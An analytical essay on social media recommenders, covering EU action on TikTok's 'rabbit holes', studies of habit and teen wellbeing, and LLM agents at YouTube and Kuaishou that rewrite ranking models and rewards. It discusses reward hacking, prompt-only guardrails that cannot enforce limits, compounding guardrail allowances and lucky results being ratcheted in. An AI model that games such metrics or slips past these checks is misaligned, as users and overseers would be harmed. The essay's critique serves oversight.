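TikTok had already noticed the problem, which it calls "concentrated content". In its 2025 risk assessment, it grouped this risk with dangerous challenges, overuse and several others, and gave them a single rating. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows why the rating is hard to trust. TikTok's main safeguard, "dispersion", is meant to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row, but the company doesn't say how many is too many. It rated the remaining risk "medium" based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Those removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules.

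European Commission investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and also obtained internal documents. They concluded that refreshing TikTok's feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't repeat the tests to settle the disagreement.

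The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would probably help someone who drifted into sad videos by lingering on a few. It might do little for a teenager with an eating disorder who asks for diet videos, so limits on repetition would still be necessary. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would similarly forbid platforms from choosing content for children based solely on engagement signals. A feed that used 99% engagement and 1% survey answers might comply, depending on how the final text defines "solely".

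All the findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether they broke the law.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Lawyers and regulators use "addictive" loosely, but economists can measure two parts of the idea. An app is habit-forming if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow. People have a self-control problem if they use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

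Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for both in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who let an app record their phone use. The economists paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their combined use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over about three weeks. This group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Without a habit, people would have gone straight back to their old level of use.

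The economists also let randomly chosen participants set daily limits for each app, starting the next day, without paying them to do so. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, about 16%, and the effect lasted for the 12 weeks of the experiment. This suggests that some participants had trouble sticking to their plans, since people who always do what they planned have no reason to limit themselves in advance.

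From these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or roughly 48 minutes a day. The estimate is larger than the effect of the limits because people partly underestimate their own problem and set limits that are too generous, and because overuse today builds a habit that increases use tomorrow.

The 31% estimate depends on the economic model as well as the measurements. It also includes the use of web browsers, which people use for much besides social media, and the participants were adults studied during the first months of the pandemic. Still, the two main results come from random assignment and agree with each other, so the study is some of the best evidence that a good part of the use is unwanted.

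The figure doesn't show how much of that comes from ranking, since people can also check a chronological feed too often. It is also an average over all the minutes people spend, whereas judging a better recommender requires knowing how many of the extra minutes are unwanted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self, none or all of those extra minutes could be unwanted, depending on how the recommender increases use.

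### Quitting for a few weeks

If people use social media more than they want to, giving it up might make them happier. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the group, and their self-reported wellbeing improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they still used Facebook less than the control group, which fits the later findings on habit.

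A far larger study in 2020 covered about 35,000 people and found smaller effects. Deactivating Facebook for six weeks before the presidential election improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although that was an exploratory result.

The participants knew they had quit, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. On the other hand, their friends stayed on the apps, and people who leave alone miss what everyone else is talking about. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, American students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students kept it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including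 themselves, give it up. So an experiment that removes one person at a time can't measure the benefit of a change that affects everyone.

Deactivation also removes the whole service, including group chats and contact with friends. Making the recommender better or worse changes the service much less, so the effect on the average user's mood is likely to be even smaller.

### The dispute over teenagers

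The lawsuits are about minors, for whom there is much less experimental evidence than for adults. Researchers cannot easily pay thousands of randomly chosen 13-year-olds to leave Instagram, so they rely mostly on surveys, and they disagree about what the surveys show.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media and smartphones are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. In several countries the rise began in the early 2010s, when teenagers moved much of their social life onto phones. It was steepest among girls, who use visual platforms such as Instagram more than boys do. Heavy users are also more likely than light users to be depressed.

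By contrast, Orben and Przybylski (2019) found in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing among more than 350,000 teenagers. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, wrote that causation may run the other way, with unhappy teenagers spending more time online. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

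Haidt and his colleagues object that "technology use" lumps television and homework together with Instagram, and that the link is much stronger when only girls and social media are considered. They are right that a broad average can hide this, but a stronger correlation doesn't establish the direction of causation.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to a natural experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, and the study compared students' mental health before and after it arrived at each. The study reports that mental health got worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, probably because students compared themselves with others. This is fairly good evidence that a social network can harm young people. But Facebook in those years was a collection of profile pages, with no ranked feed for most of the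 period, so the harm didn't come from an engagement-based recommender.

The evidence for a small average harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large one, and there is very little evidence on how much of the harm comes from better ranking.

### Small averages and badly affected people

An app can seriously harm a minority of teenagers even if its average effect is small. If 5% of teenagers are vulnerable, and an app worsens their mental health by a full standard deviation but has no effect on the other 95%, the average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, which many researchers would call negligible.

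Suppose 10% of teenagers would be clinically depressed without the app, and that the vulnerable ones start out no worse than the rest. If mental health follows a bell curve, the app raises the depression rate in the vulnerable group from 10% to about 39%. That is roughly 1,450 additional cases among 100,000 teenagers overall. A simple experiment would need about 6,400 people in each group to detect the average effect (16/0.05²), and far more to identify who was harmed.

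An average benefit can also hide harm to some people. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch teenagers about their mood six times a day for a week. After browsing other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest felt no different. The sample was small and the study short, so the percentages are rough, and feeling worse for an hour is not an illness. But the group's average would suggest that browsing is mildly good for teenagers, which would be misleading for the one in ten who tended to feel worse.

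None of this proves that heavy users are the ones being harmed. Some people use an app for six hours a day because they are already lonely or ill, and the app may be helping them. The figures in the example are invented, and the real vulnerable group could be larger, smaller or less badly affected. But the example does show how the Los Angeles jury and the National Academies committee can both be right, because the jurors had to decide what had happened to one woman and the committee was asked about a population.

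Platforms have the data to study the minority directly, and TikTok seems to have run a relevant experiment. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, that discussed Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide on the app. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. It is impossible to know whether those changes would have saved him.

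## YouTube's self-evolving recommender: language models that rewrite the ranking system

For most of the ranking changes described so far, engineers came up with the idea, wrote the code and set up the tests. At YouTube, LLM agents now do much of this work. An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the result. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google built these agents on its Gemini models and used them to improve the ranking of videos on YouTube's watch page, where people choose what to watch next.

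### The model the agents set out to improve

The ranking model uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take the actions that bring the most reward over time. Here an action is a way of ordering the videos, and the reward is a number that YouTube computes from what the user does afterwards. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, explain the approach, which rests on an idea called lift. The lift of a video is the future reward if the user clicks on it, minus the future reward if the user ignores the whole list. The second figure isn't zero, because people who leave the watch page often find something on the home page instead. The model ranks videos by:

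P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

In an invented example, a user who ignores the list will bring a reward of 8 elsewhere on YouTube. Video A has a first term of 0.8 and a reward of 10 if clicked, while video B has 0.5 and 14. Multiplying the two numbers gives A 8 and B 7, so A wins. Lift first subtracts the 8 from each reward, so A scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and B wins with 0.5 × 6 = 3. A is more likely to be clicked, but the user would have found something nearly as good without it.

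When Wu and colleagues removed the subtraction in a live test, the watch page's contribution to the main metric rose by 0.2% (95% confidence interval 0.14% to 0.26%), but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46% (0.43% to 0.49%). A page's numbers can therefore improve because it takes viewers from other pages, which is why the results for the agents' changes include both a platform-level metric and a surface-level metric, which covers a single part of YouTube.

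### One optimisation inside another

Wang and colleagues describe the agents' task as two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training. A model has weights θ (theta), which training adjusts, and a configuration Φ (phi), which somebody has to choose beforehand. The configuration includes the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the architecture of the network and the definition of the reward. Training on the logs D looks for the weights that give the smallest loss L, a measure of the model's prediction errors:

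θ*(Φ) = arg min L(D; θ, Φ)

The outer problem is to find the configuration whose trained model does best with real users:

Φ* = arg max E[M(θ*(Φ))], subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for the north-star metrics, E for the expected value, and G for system constraints, such as training cost, which must stay below a limit C.

The inner problem is easier because software can calculate how a small change in any weight affects the loss. No such calculation exists for how a new configuration will affect M, so someone has to train a model with it, show the results to users and wait days or weeks. Suppose one configuration rewards every minute watched, and another also subtracts points when people close a video within ten seconds. Even if each model learns its own reward perfectly, only a live test can show which of them raises the north-star metrics.

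Companies have long used software to tune numerical settings in the outer problem, but that software searches only the options that engineers give it. A language model can read the production code and write a component that wasn't among those options.

### A fast loop and a slow one

The offline agent produces ideas and uses stored data to discard most of them. The online agent tests the rest on live users. Both use an experiment journal, which records the code for each past change and its offline and live results.

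In each round, the offline agent gets a prompt with the current configuration, the journal, some limits and the metrics to raise, ranked by importance. It briefly explains each proposal and writes the change as a "diff", which contains only the lines that differ from the existing version. When engineers asked for complete files, the model tended to leave out settings that should have stayed the same. Another call to the language model then checks the code for errors.

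The prompt also assigns one of three roles. A model given the whole codebase at once tends to make mistakes because of code unrelated to its task.

| Role | What it changes | How it screens ideas offline |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The rule for adjusting the weights, and its settings | Trains candidates and compares their loss |
| Architecture | The structure of the network | Trains candidates and compares their loss |
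| Reward | What the model is trained to seek | Looks for correlations with behaviour such as long watches |

The best proposals join a queue, where engineers can add their own ideas or change the order. The online agent checks that each proposal will run, waits for the trained model and gives that model a share of YouTube's traffic. It can stop the test if a metric crosses a set limit. After the test, it adds the results to the journal, so the offline agent can learn when an idea with good offline results failed with users.

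According to Wang and colleagues, people only have to supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. They can also steer the agents towards a subject through the prompt. The agents can rewrite the reward, but the north-star metrics YouTube uses to judge the result are given to them as part of the task.

### Small gains and faster training

Wang and colleagues list six changes that the agents discovered. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

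| Role | Change | Platform-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | New optimiser, RMSprop | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
| Optimiser | Training four times as fast | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Optimiser | Training twice as fast again | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| Architecture | Gated path | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
| Architecture | Refined gate | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
| Reward | Three new signals | +0.03%* | +0.13%* |

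The statistically significant gains range from 0.03% to 0.06% on the platform-level metric and from 0.09% to 0.14% on the surface-level metric. Their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, so each can extend at most from just above zero to about twice the measured gain. That upper limit is about 0.06% for the 0.03% gain and about 0.12% for the 0.06% gains.

The refined gate clearly helped the part of YouTube where it was used, but it may not have helped the platform as a whole. If its test was about as precise as the one for the reward, the interval for the platform-wide effect runs from roughly −0.05% to +0.01%. That would be consistent with the gate mostly moving viewing from one page to another.

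None of the changes to the optimiser or the architecture was new to machine learning. RMSprop, an old, standard method, replaced Adagrad. Adagrad makes smaller and smaller adjustments as training goes on, while RMSprop gives more weight to recent data and so keeps learning at a steadier pace. YouTube's engineers had kept Adagrad because tuning a new optimiser took too much of their time. The gated path resembles a published design that multiplies parts of the network's input by learned values, which lets the network reduce the influence of whatever is irrelevant in a given context. The agents' advantage was that they could try hundreds of such ideas.

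The two speed-ups cut training time to an eighth, mainly through different batch sizes (how many examples the model processes at once), fewer passes over the data and new optimiser settings. Neither had a significant effect on the platform-level metric. The offline agent trains its candidates the same way, so the agents also improved their own search, which could test eight times as many candidates with the same computers.

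### Compared with the engineers

Wang and colleagues report that the agents' changes outperformed baselines designed by YouTube's engineers. The changes were therefore improvements, but not necessarily larger than the ones engineers usually make.

Some of the engineers' own changes had much larger effects than the agents' changes. In 2024, Wu and colleagues replaced YouTube's hand-built ranking formula with a first version of the lift model, which raised their top-line metric by 0.21% (0.04% to 0.38%). Their improved model of how people click through a list added another 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%), about eleven times the agents' largest platform-level gain. The two gains may not be measured on the same metric, and a formula that nobody had replaced for years leaves more room for improvement than a system that engineers have already rebuilt.

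The agents' clearest advantage is the number of experiments they make possible. Engineers ran between one and ten a week and spent one to ten hours on each. With the agents, the number rose to about a hundred a week. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time for each of these at zero hours, a figure that can't include the time people spend reviewing the results.

The agents also worked on a second part of YouTube that uses different data and a different model. They produced valid ideas within a few rounds and raised the north-star metrics there too, so the method isn't limited to the watch page.

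### Which parts of the system matter

To find out why the agents did well, the researchers removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, a method called ablation. They ran each variant six times in the optimiser role, with 70 ideas per run. The full system told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was an expert engineer and gave it the complete journal sorted by loss.

This version did better than every alternative. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash found configurations with a higher loss, which suggests that the system would improve with stronger language models. Results were also worse without the expert role, without any journal, with only the best one or five past results, and with the full journal in date order. Failed attempts apparently help the model avoid bad directions, but they help more when the good results are easy to distinguish from the bad.

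Two other problems showed up in use. When its journal was empty, the agent proposed textbook improvements. It also made only tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11, unless the prompt explicitly asked for a mix of cautious and adventurous ideas.

The ablations measured only offline loss on one task. Loss is useless for judging a reward design, so the ablations can't show which language model or prompt is best for designing rewards.

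### Why rewards need a different test

Changing the optimiser or architecture helps a model learn the same task, but changing the reward gives it a different task. Models trained on different rewards can't be compared by their loss, because some rewards are easier to predict. If the reward were zero for every video, for example, a model could reach a loss of zero without learning anything. If the loss is the average squared error, measuring watch time in seconds instead of minutes also makes it 3,600 times as large. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based only on clicks will usually have a lower loss than one that combines clicks with satisfaction, since satisfaction is harder to predict.

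The reward role therefore searches the logs for signals that correlate with behaviour YouTube considers desirable, such as long watches. This is much faster than a live test, but a correlation can come from differences between people rather than between videos.

For example, suppose heavy users finish 60% of the videos they start and share 40% of them, while light users finish 20% and share 10%. Within each group, people are just as likely to finish the videos they share as the ones they don't. If each group starts 1,000 videos, people share 500 in total and finish 260 of those, or 52%. They finish 540 of the other 1,500, or 36%. In the combined logs, sharing looks like a sign that someone will finish a video, but only because heavy users do more of both.

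The experts at the workshop Sigerson and colleagues describe expected this kind of bias on every platform, because people with more free time are more active both now and later. They cite a 21-month ad experiment at the music service Pandora, in which statistical methods based on observed behaviour often gave biased estimates of long-term effects and sometimes got their direction wrong.

YouTube's live tests should catch many of these mistakes, since a useless signal won't raise the north-star metrics. But they can't recover a good signal that the offline search has already rejected. For example, a signal showing that people regret certain videos they watched to the end would give the model information that watch time can't. It would still look like a poor candidate, because it would correlate poorly, or even negatively, with long watches.

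### A reward written by agents

The reward that reached YouTube's users adds three signals: how attached the user is to the channel, the quality of the video, and whether the user is "actively engaging with content on the site". Wang and colleagues call the result "a remarkable feat", because human engineers often spend months on rewards that lead nowhere. The reward had the smallest significant effect on the platform-level metric, at 0.03%, but its surface-level gain was close to the largest.

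The new reward's effect on users depends a good deal on how it defines active engagement. If the signal separates people who are watching from people who fell asleep with autoplay on, it stops the model from learning that a six-hour overnight session was a success. If it counts comments and clicks, it could favour videos that provoke arguments, as counting comments did on Facebook after 2018. Attachment to a channel may reflect a lasting interest, but rewarding it could make it harder for new channels to find viewers.

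The agent redefined what the ranking model learns from, but YouTube still decided what counted as success in the live test. The paper therefore overstates the agent's authority when it describes the agent as "redefining the business logic of success".

### The case for richer rewards

Wang and colleagues argue that a more complex reward can serve people better than a simple one. If a model has learned to recommend clickbait, for example, an agent that understands what clickbait is can propose a penalty for clicks that people quickly abandon, whereas tuning software can only change the weight on clicks. They think a good reward has to combine watch time, survey answers, signs that people come back and many other signals, which requires understanding what those signals mean.

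Earlier work at Google supports the argument. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than two million survey answers from a large recommendation platform. People who had watched similar shares of an item often gave it very different ratings, so a model that learns only from viewing can't distinguish their experiences.

Only about 2% of people answered the surveys, and the platform had roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals. As Meta did for Facebook Reels, the researchers trained part of the recommender to predict the missing answers, and they included the predictions in the reward. In live tests, satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although the reward didn't directly include either. Many other methods still use behaviour as a stand-in for satisfaction,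 according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026).

Variety can also be part of a reward. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed about two million people who rarely visited a large platform. Only 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months, and one of the best early signs was that they watched a wider range of topics. The researchers then multiplied the usual reward for a video by:

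exp[5 × (variety after watching − variety before)]

They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when someone's viewing is spread more evenly over more topics. Suppose a person has watched 25 cooking videos and 25 football videos. A first sailing video raises the entropy from 0.693 to 0.776, so it earns about 1.5 times the usual reward, while another cooking video earns almost exactly the usual amount. In a live test, this reward improved measures of users' enjoyment and of how often they came back, and the effects grew over time.

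These are good reasons to move beyond clicks and minutes, but the engineers in both studies chose signals clearly connected to users' interests and then tested them. An agent that searches for anything correlated with long watches may find such a signal or a more precise way to keep people watching.

### What "satisfaction" refers to

Wang and colleagues describe their aim throughout the paper as "long-term user satisfaction", but they don't name the metrics in the results table. In the abstract, they refer to rewards that target "long-term user engagement", and their example of a north-star metric is watch time. If the platform-level metric is watch time, a gain of 0.06% means that people watched slightly more, but it doesn't show whether the extra viewing satisfied them.

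Related work at Google uses the idea in at least two ways. Wu and colleagues based their main metric on satisfaction with the videos people watched, and cite an earlier version of the survey work by Christakopoulou and colleagues. Wang, Sharma and colleagues studied more frequent visits, assuming that people return more often as their experience improves. Their second experiment made the reward for a video eleven times as large if the user watched it and soon came back to the home page for another good watch. People who can't stop checking the app also return often, so frequent visits are an imperfect measure of satisfaction.

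The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) suggests that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control to check whether a platform serves their long-term preferences. Such a survey could compare users with and without the agents' changes, but only if YouTube told the researchers who was in each group.

### The limit in the prompt

The published prompt contains one specific guardrail, which is that the agent must keep "Metric#3" from rising by more than 1%. Since this is an upper limit, a higher value must be bad, but the name is a placeholder that could stand for reports of harmful videos, complaints or computing costs. Wang and colleagues say such limits prevent "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want.

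An instruction in a prompt can't enforce a limit by itself. The offline agent writes its proposals before they are tested on users, so it has to estimate their effect on Metric#3 from earlier results in the journal. The instruction probably still helps by discouraging ideas that have broken the limit before. Enforcement depends on the online agent, which monitors the metrics during a live test and can stop it, and on the people who review the results.

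An allowance of 1% is much larger than gains of 0.06%, but some secondary metrics vary a lot. Wu and colleagues considered a 1.46% change in one of theirs small. The greater concern is that the allowance compounds over many launches. If each change can raise Metric#3 by 1% over the previous version, ten changes can raise it by 10.5% without any of them breaking the rule. YouTube could detect this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

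## Kuaishou's AgentX: 374 ideas in three weeks

YouTube's agents work mainly on the models that rank videos. AgentX, which Kuaishou described in June 2026, mostly rewrites "strategies", the formulas and rules that turn a model's predictions into the order of a feed. *AgentX* (AgentX team, 2026) also reports counts of what happened to every idea over three weeks, including the hundreds that failed. Readers can use these counts to estimate how good the ideas were, which they couldn't do from a list of successful launches.

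### From a vague goal to a verdict

AgentX has four parts. One of them, the Brainstorm Agent, starts with a loosely worded goal, such as raising watch time without harming other measures. It records what it may and may not change, then proposes up to five ideas at a time. It draws on past experiments, descriptions of Kuaishou's code, user data and research papers, which makes it less likely to repeat a failed test or rely on data the ranking system doesn't have. Another agent reviews the ideas and passes on at most two per round. A person then approves, revises, defers or rejects each one.

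The Developing Agent turns an approved idea into code. Its most dangerous mistakes produce no error message. An early version invented plausible names for data fields that didn't exist. The agent can also write a correct formula without connecting it to the feed, so the live test compares two identical feeds. The agent therefore has to look up every data field before using it and complete a trial run before any real user sees the change. New features stay off until a test turns them on.

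The Evaluation Agent handles the live test. It looks for groups of users who behaved alike beforehand, uses CUPED when it has enough earlier data, and recommends keeping, extending or discarding the change. It also stores the reasons for each failure so the Brainstorm Agent can avoid similar ideas. A person still has to create the experiment on Kuaishou's testing platform and authorise its gradual rollout.

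The fourth part revises the agents' instructions. One language model reads records of earlier sessions and describes what went wrong, for example that the proposals cited no evidence. Another then edits one agent's instructions. AgentX tries the old and new instructions on the same tasks and adopts the new ones only if they score better. The underlying language model stays the same.

Over one series of five edits, the proposals' average score rose from 75% to 98%. A language model scores the proposals based on what engineers asked for in earlier sessions, so the rise means that proposals became more complete and easier to code. It doesn't show that viewers would like the results better. In one coding task, the scoring model also misjudged why the code had failed, and the edit that followed lowered the score from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5. The side-by-side comparison is meant to reject such edits.

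### What happened to the ideas

Three AgentX workers, or running copies of the system, produced ideas for Kuaishou's main feed and for its local services business.

| | Main feed | Local services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 361 | 13 | 374 |
| Passed review | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Tested live | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Fit for release | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The AgentX team credits the eight main-feed results with a cumulative gain of 0.561% in time spent on the app, and the other two with more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

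According to Quartr's *Kuaishou Technology (1024) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026), the average daily user spent 134 minutes a day on the app, so a 0.561% increase is about 45 seconds. Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) reports 417 million daily users a year later. An extra 45 seconds for each of them would total 5.2 million hours a day.

Of the 268 ideas that failed review, 64.7% had a conflict over test parameters, which are settings in the ranking code such as the weight on shares. If one experiment already sets that weight for a group of users, a second can't set it differently for the same people. Another 14.5% needed data about users or videos that the ranking system didn't have. Only 1.2%, about three ideas, were classed as weak or risky.

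The AgentX team concludes that the bottleneck is "operational rather than algorithmic". The figures don't support this as well as they seem to, because the team filed each idea under the first reason that applied, and parameter conflicts came first on its list. An idea that was both weak and blocked by a conflict counts only as a conflict. The 100 ideas that reached users are better evidence of quality, and 90 of them failed. The roughly 173 blocked ideas were probably no better.

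The conflicts also cast doubt on the claim that adding workers raises output almost in proportion because ideas never compete for a shared resource. Test parameters are a shared resource, and ideas competed for them more than for anything else. The team suggests checking for conflicts before the agents start brainstorming, which would prevent wasted proposals but wouldn't make more parameters available.

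The team is also generous to its coding agent, attributing over 95% of coding failures to infrastructure. About 70% of the failures were wiring mistakes, violations of the compiler's rules and badly structured branches. Most programmers would call those bugs, even if better templates could prevent them. The failures did little damage overall, since all but six of the 106 approved ideas reached a live test.

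### An agent's week and an engineer's week

The AgentX team also compared each worker's output with that of an engineer using the traditional workflow.

| Per worker and week | AgentX | Engineer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent experiments | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Releasable results | 1.1 | 0.08 | 13.8 |
| Gain in app time | 0.0623% | 0.0167% | 3.7 |
| Share of ideas that became releasable | 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.53 |

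An AgentX worker produced 13.8 times as many releasable results as the engineer but only 3.7 times the gain in app time, so each of its results added about a quarter as much on average (3.7/13.8 = 0.27). By this calculation, the engineer's average result added 0.21% to app time and AgentX's added 0.057%.

The comparison is slightly unfair to AgentX, because its two local services results were meant to raise revenue rather than app time. Dividing the 0.561% among the eight main-feed results gives 0.070% each, about a third of the engineer's figure. But some of the engineer's results may also have had goals other than app time, and excluding them would widen the gap again.

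The engineer's lead in the share of ideas that succeed is harder to interpret, because engineers discard most of their bad ideas before writing anything down, while AgentX's count includes every proposal. Of the 106 AgentX ideas that passed review, 9.4% became releasable, so on that count AgentX is ahead of the engineer's 5.1%.

The team calls the 3.7-fold gain an increase "per unit of human capacity", but an AgentX worker is software. People reviewed its ideas, set up its experiments and approved its rollouts, and the comparison leaves out their hours. If each AgentX worker needed half of one person's working time, the gain per person would be about 7.5 times the engineer's. If it needed two people full time, the gain per person would be less than twice the engineer's. The team also doesn't say how many engineers it used for the comparison or what they were working on.

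Over the three weeks, the number of concurrent experiments grew from 15 to 60, the share of ideas passing review rose from 15% to 45%, and releasable results rose from two a week to five. The AgentX team takes this as a sign that the system was producing "more of the right ideas". But releasable results per concurrent experiment fell from 13% to 8%. That fall may mean little, because there were so few results and some of the last week's tests may not have finished. Still, the figures are much stronger evidence of more testing than of better ideas.

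### How many of the ten are real

Some of the ten successes were probably luck. The formula for the false share of wins can estimate how many, assuming that every idea had one independent test, a useless change had a 2.5% chance of passing, and a good one had an 80% chance. Ten of 100 ideas would then pass if slightly fewer than ten were good. Those ten would include about 7.7 good ideas and 2.3 useless ones, so about two of the ten releasable results would do nothing for users or the company.

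The result hardly depends on the assumed 80%. Even if all 100 ideas were useless, only 2.5 would be expected to pass.

The number of chances each idea gets to pass matters much more. An idea that fails may come back in a revised form, and the Evaluation Agent can extend a test whose result is unclear. If every useless idea had two independent chances, about 4.9% of them would pass at least once, and between four and five of the ten results would be false. However, AgentX requires a minimum effect as well as statistical significance, which excludes some lucky results. The AgentX team doesn't report a correction for the number of tests. Neither does *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes a similar agent system and reports gains for 16 groups of users in one business without confidence intervals.

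It is also unclear whether the AgentX team measured its total gain of 0.561% directly or added up eight separate gains, which would probably overstate the total. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) are more careful in *AutoLR*, which covers an agent system at the Chinese company NetEase. They add up the viewing-time gains from nine releases on a gaming app to get 10.83%, but warn that the sum isn't an estimate of the combined effect.

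False successes can also mislead the agents later. Zhang and colleagues describe a "KEEP ratchet", in which an agent system accepts a change because of a lucky measurement and uses it as the baseline for the next round. If this happens repeatedly, the record shows steady progress even though the recommender has hardly improved. Their example concerns offline scores, while AgentX relies on live tests, which are better evidence. But AgentX's Brainstorm Agent learns from past results, so a lucky success can still lead to a series of similar proposals.

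### Videos that people share, save and replay

The AgentX team describes one releasable result in detail. The goal was to increase watch time in the main feed without disturbing "real-show", the number of videos that appear on people's screens. The Brainstorm Agent proposed five ideas, including one to protect users who react negatively to what they see. It chose to boost videos that people share, save or replay, on the theory that such videos have value beyond watch time.

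The Developing Agent multiplied each video's existing score, based on relevance, by a bonus:

Score = relevance × (1 + β × P)

P is a combined score for sharing, saving and replaying, and β sets the size of the bonus. In the live test, watch time rose by 0.021%, which wasn't statistically reliable. The number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and people's feeds scored slightly lower on measures of variety and surprise.

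The Evaluation Agent attributed the weak result partly to "bait-like" videos, which get people to share or replay them without being any good. This was a plausible guess, but the test hadn't measured which videos were bait. The agents then changed the formula in three ways:

Score = expected watch time × (1 + β(user) × max(P − τ, 0))

The base score now reflected watch time instead of relevance, the size of the bonus depended on how active the user was, and only videos with P above a threshold τ received a bonus. In the second test, watch time rose by 0.071%, and the guardrail measures of user experience remained stable. The gain is almost exactly the average for AgentX's main-feed results.

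The AgentX team calls the threshold "quality gating", but it uses the same P as before. In an invented example, β is 0.5 for everyone and τ is 0.3.

| Video | P | Bonus multiplier before | Bonus multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank with a misleading title | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Repair tutorial | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Quiet music clip | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The prank's advantage over the tutorial grows from 12% to about 14%, while the music clip loses its bonus. A threshold on P removes bait only if bait tends to have a lower P than good videos, but the original worry was that some bait has a high P. To identify bait, the system would need different information, such as whether viewers said afterwards that the video had misled them.

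The larger gain may not have come from the threshold. A score built on watch time should increase watch time, with or without a bonus for sharing. The agents made all three changes at once, so their test can't separate the effects. Testing the new base score by itself would have shown whether sharing and saving added anything.

People also saw 0.118% more videos in the second test, so the average time per video fell by about 0.05%. They may have found more to enjoy or spent longer searching, and watch time doesn't distinguish the two. The account of the second test gives no figures for variety, so we can't tell whether the earlier fall in variety continued. The attempt to reward value beyond watch time ended with a formula based more directly on watch time.

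### Guardrails that allow exceptions

AgentX checks every promising change against guardrail metrics, which are more flexible than fixed limits. Each business area, such as advertising or live streaming, has its own set. A change to the ads mainly has to satisfy the advertising metrics and a few measures of system-wide stability. AgentX then combines several business objectives into one "exchange" score, based on lifetime value, so a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another.

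Severe damage still blocks a change. Moderate damage sends it to human reviewers, who can approve an exception if the benefit is large enough. Some measures are only for monitoring and can't block a change.

The AgentX team's main reason is that strict limits would reject too many good changes by accident. If a change has no effect on 20 unrelated guardrail metrics, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. An engineer with one experiment can look into a false alarm, but people supervising 60 experiments would soon be overwhelmed. Separate guardrails for each business area also reduce the number of irrelevant metrics.

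The objection is that some losses shouldn't be accepted whatever the gain elsewhere. Suppose a change raises advertising revenue by 1% and lowers satisfaction in surveys by 0.5%, and the exchange score gives both the same weight. The change scores +0.5 and passes. If Kuaishou had decided that satisfaction must not fall by more than 0.2%, the same change would fail however much revenue it brought in. Zhang and colleagues apply this stricter rule at NetEase, where a model can have the best overall score and still be rejected for harming a protected metric.

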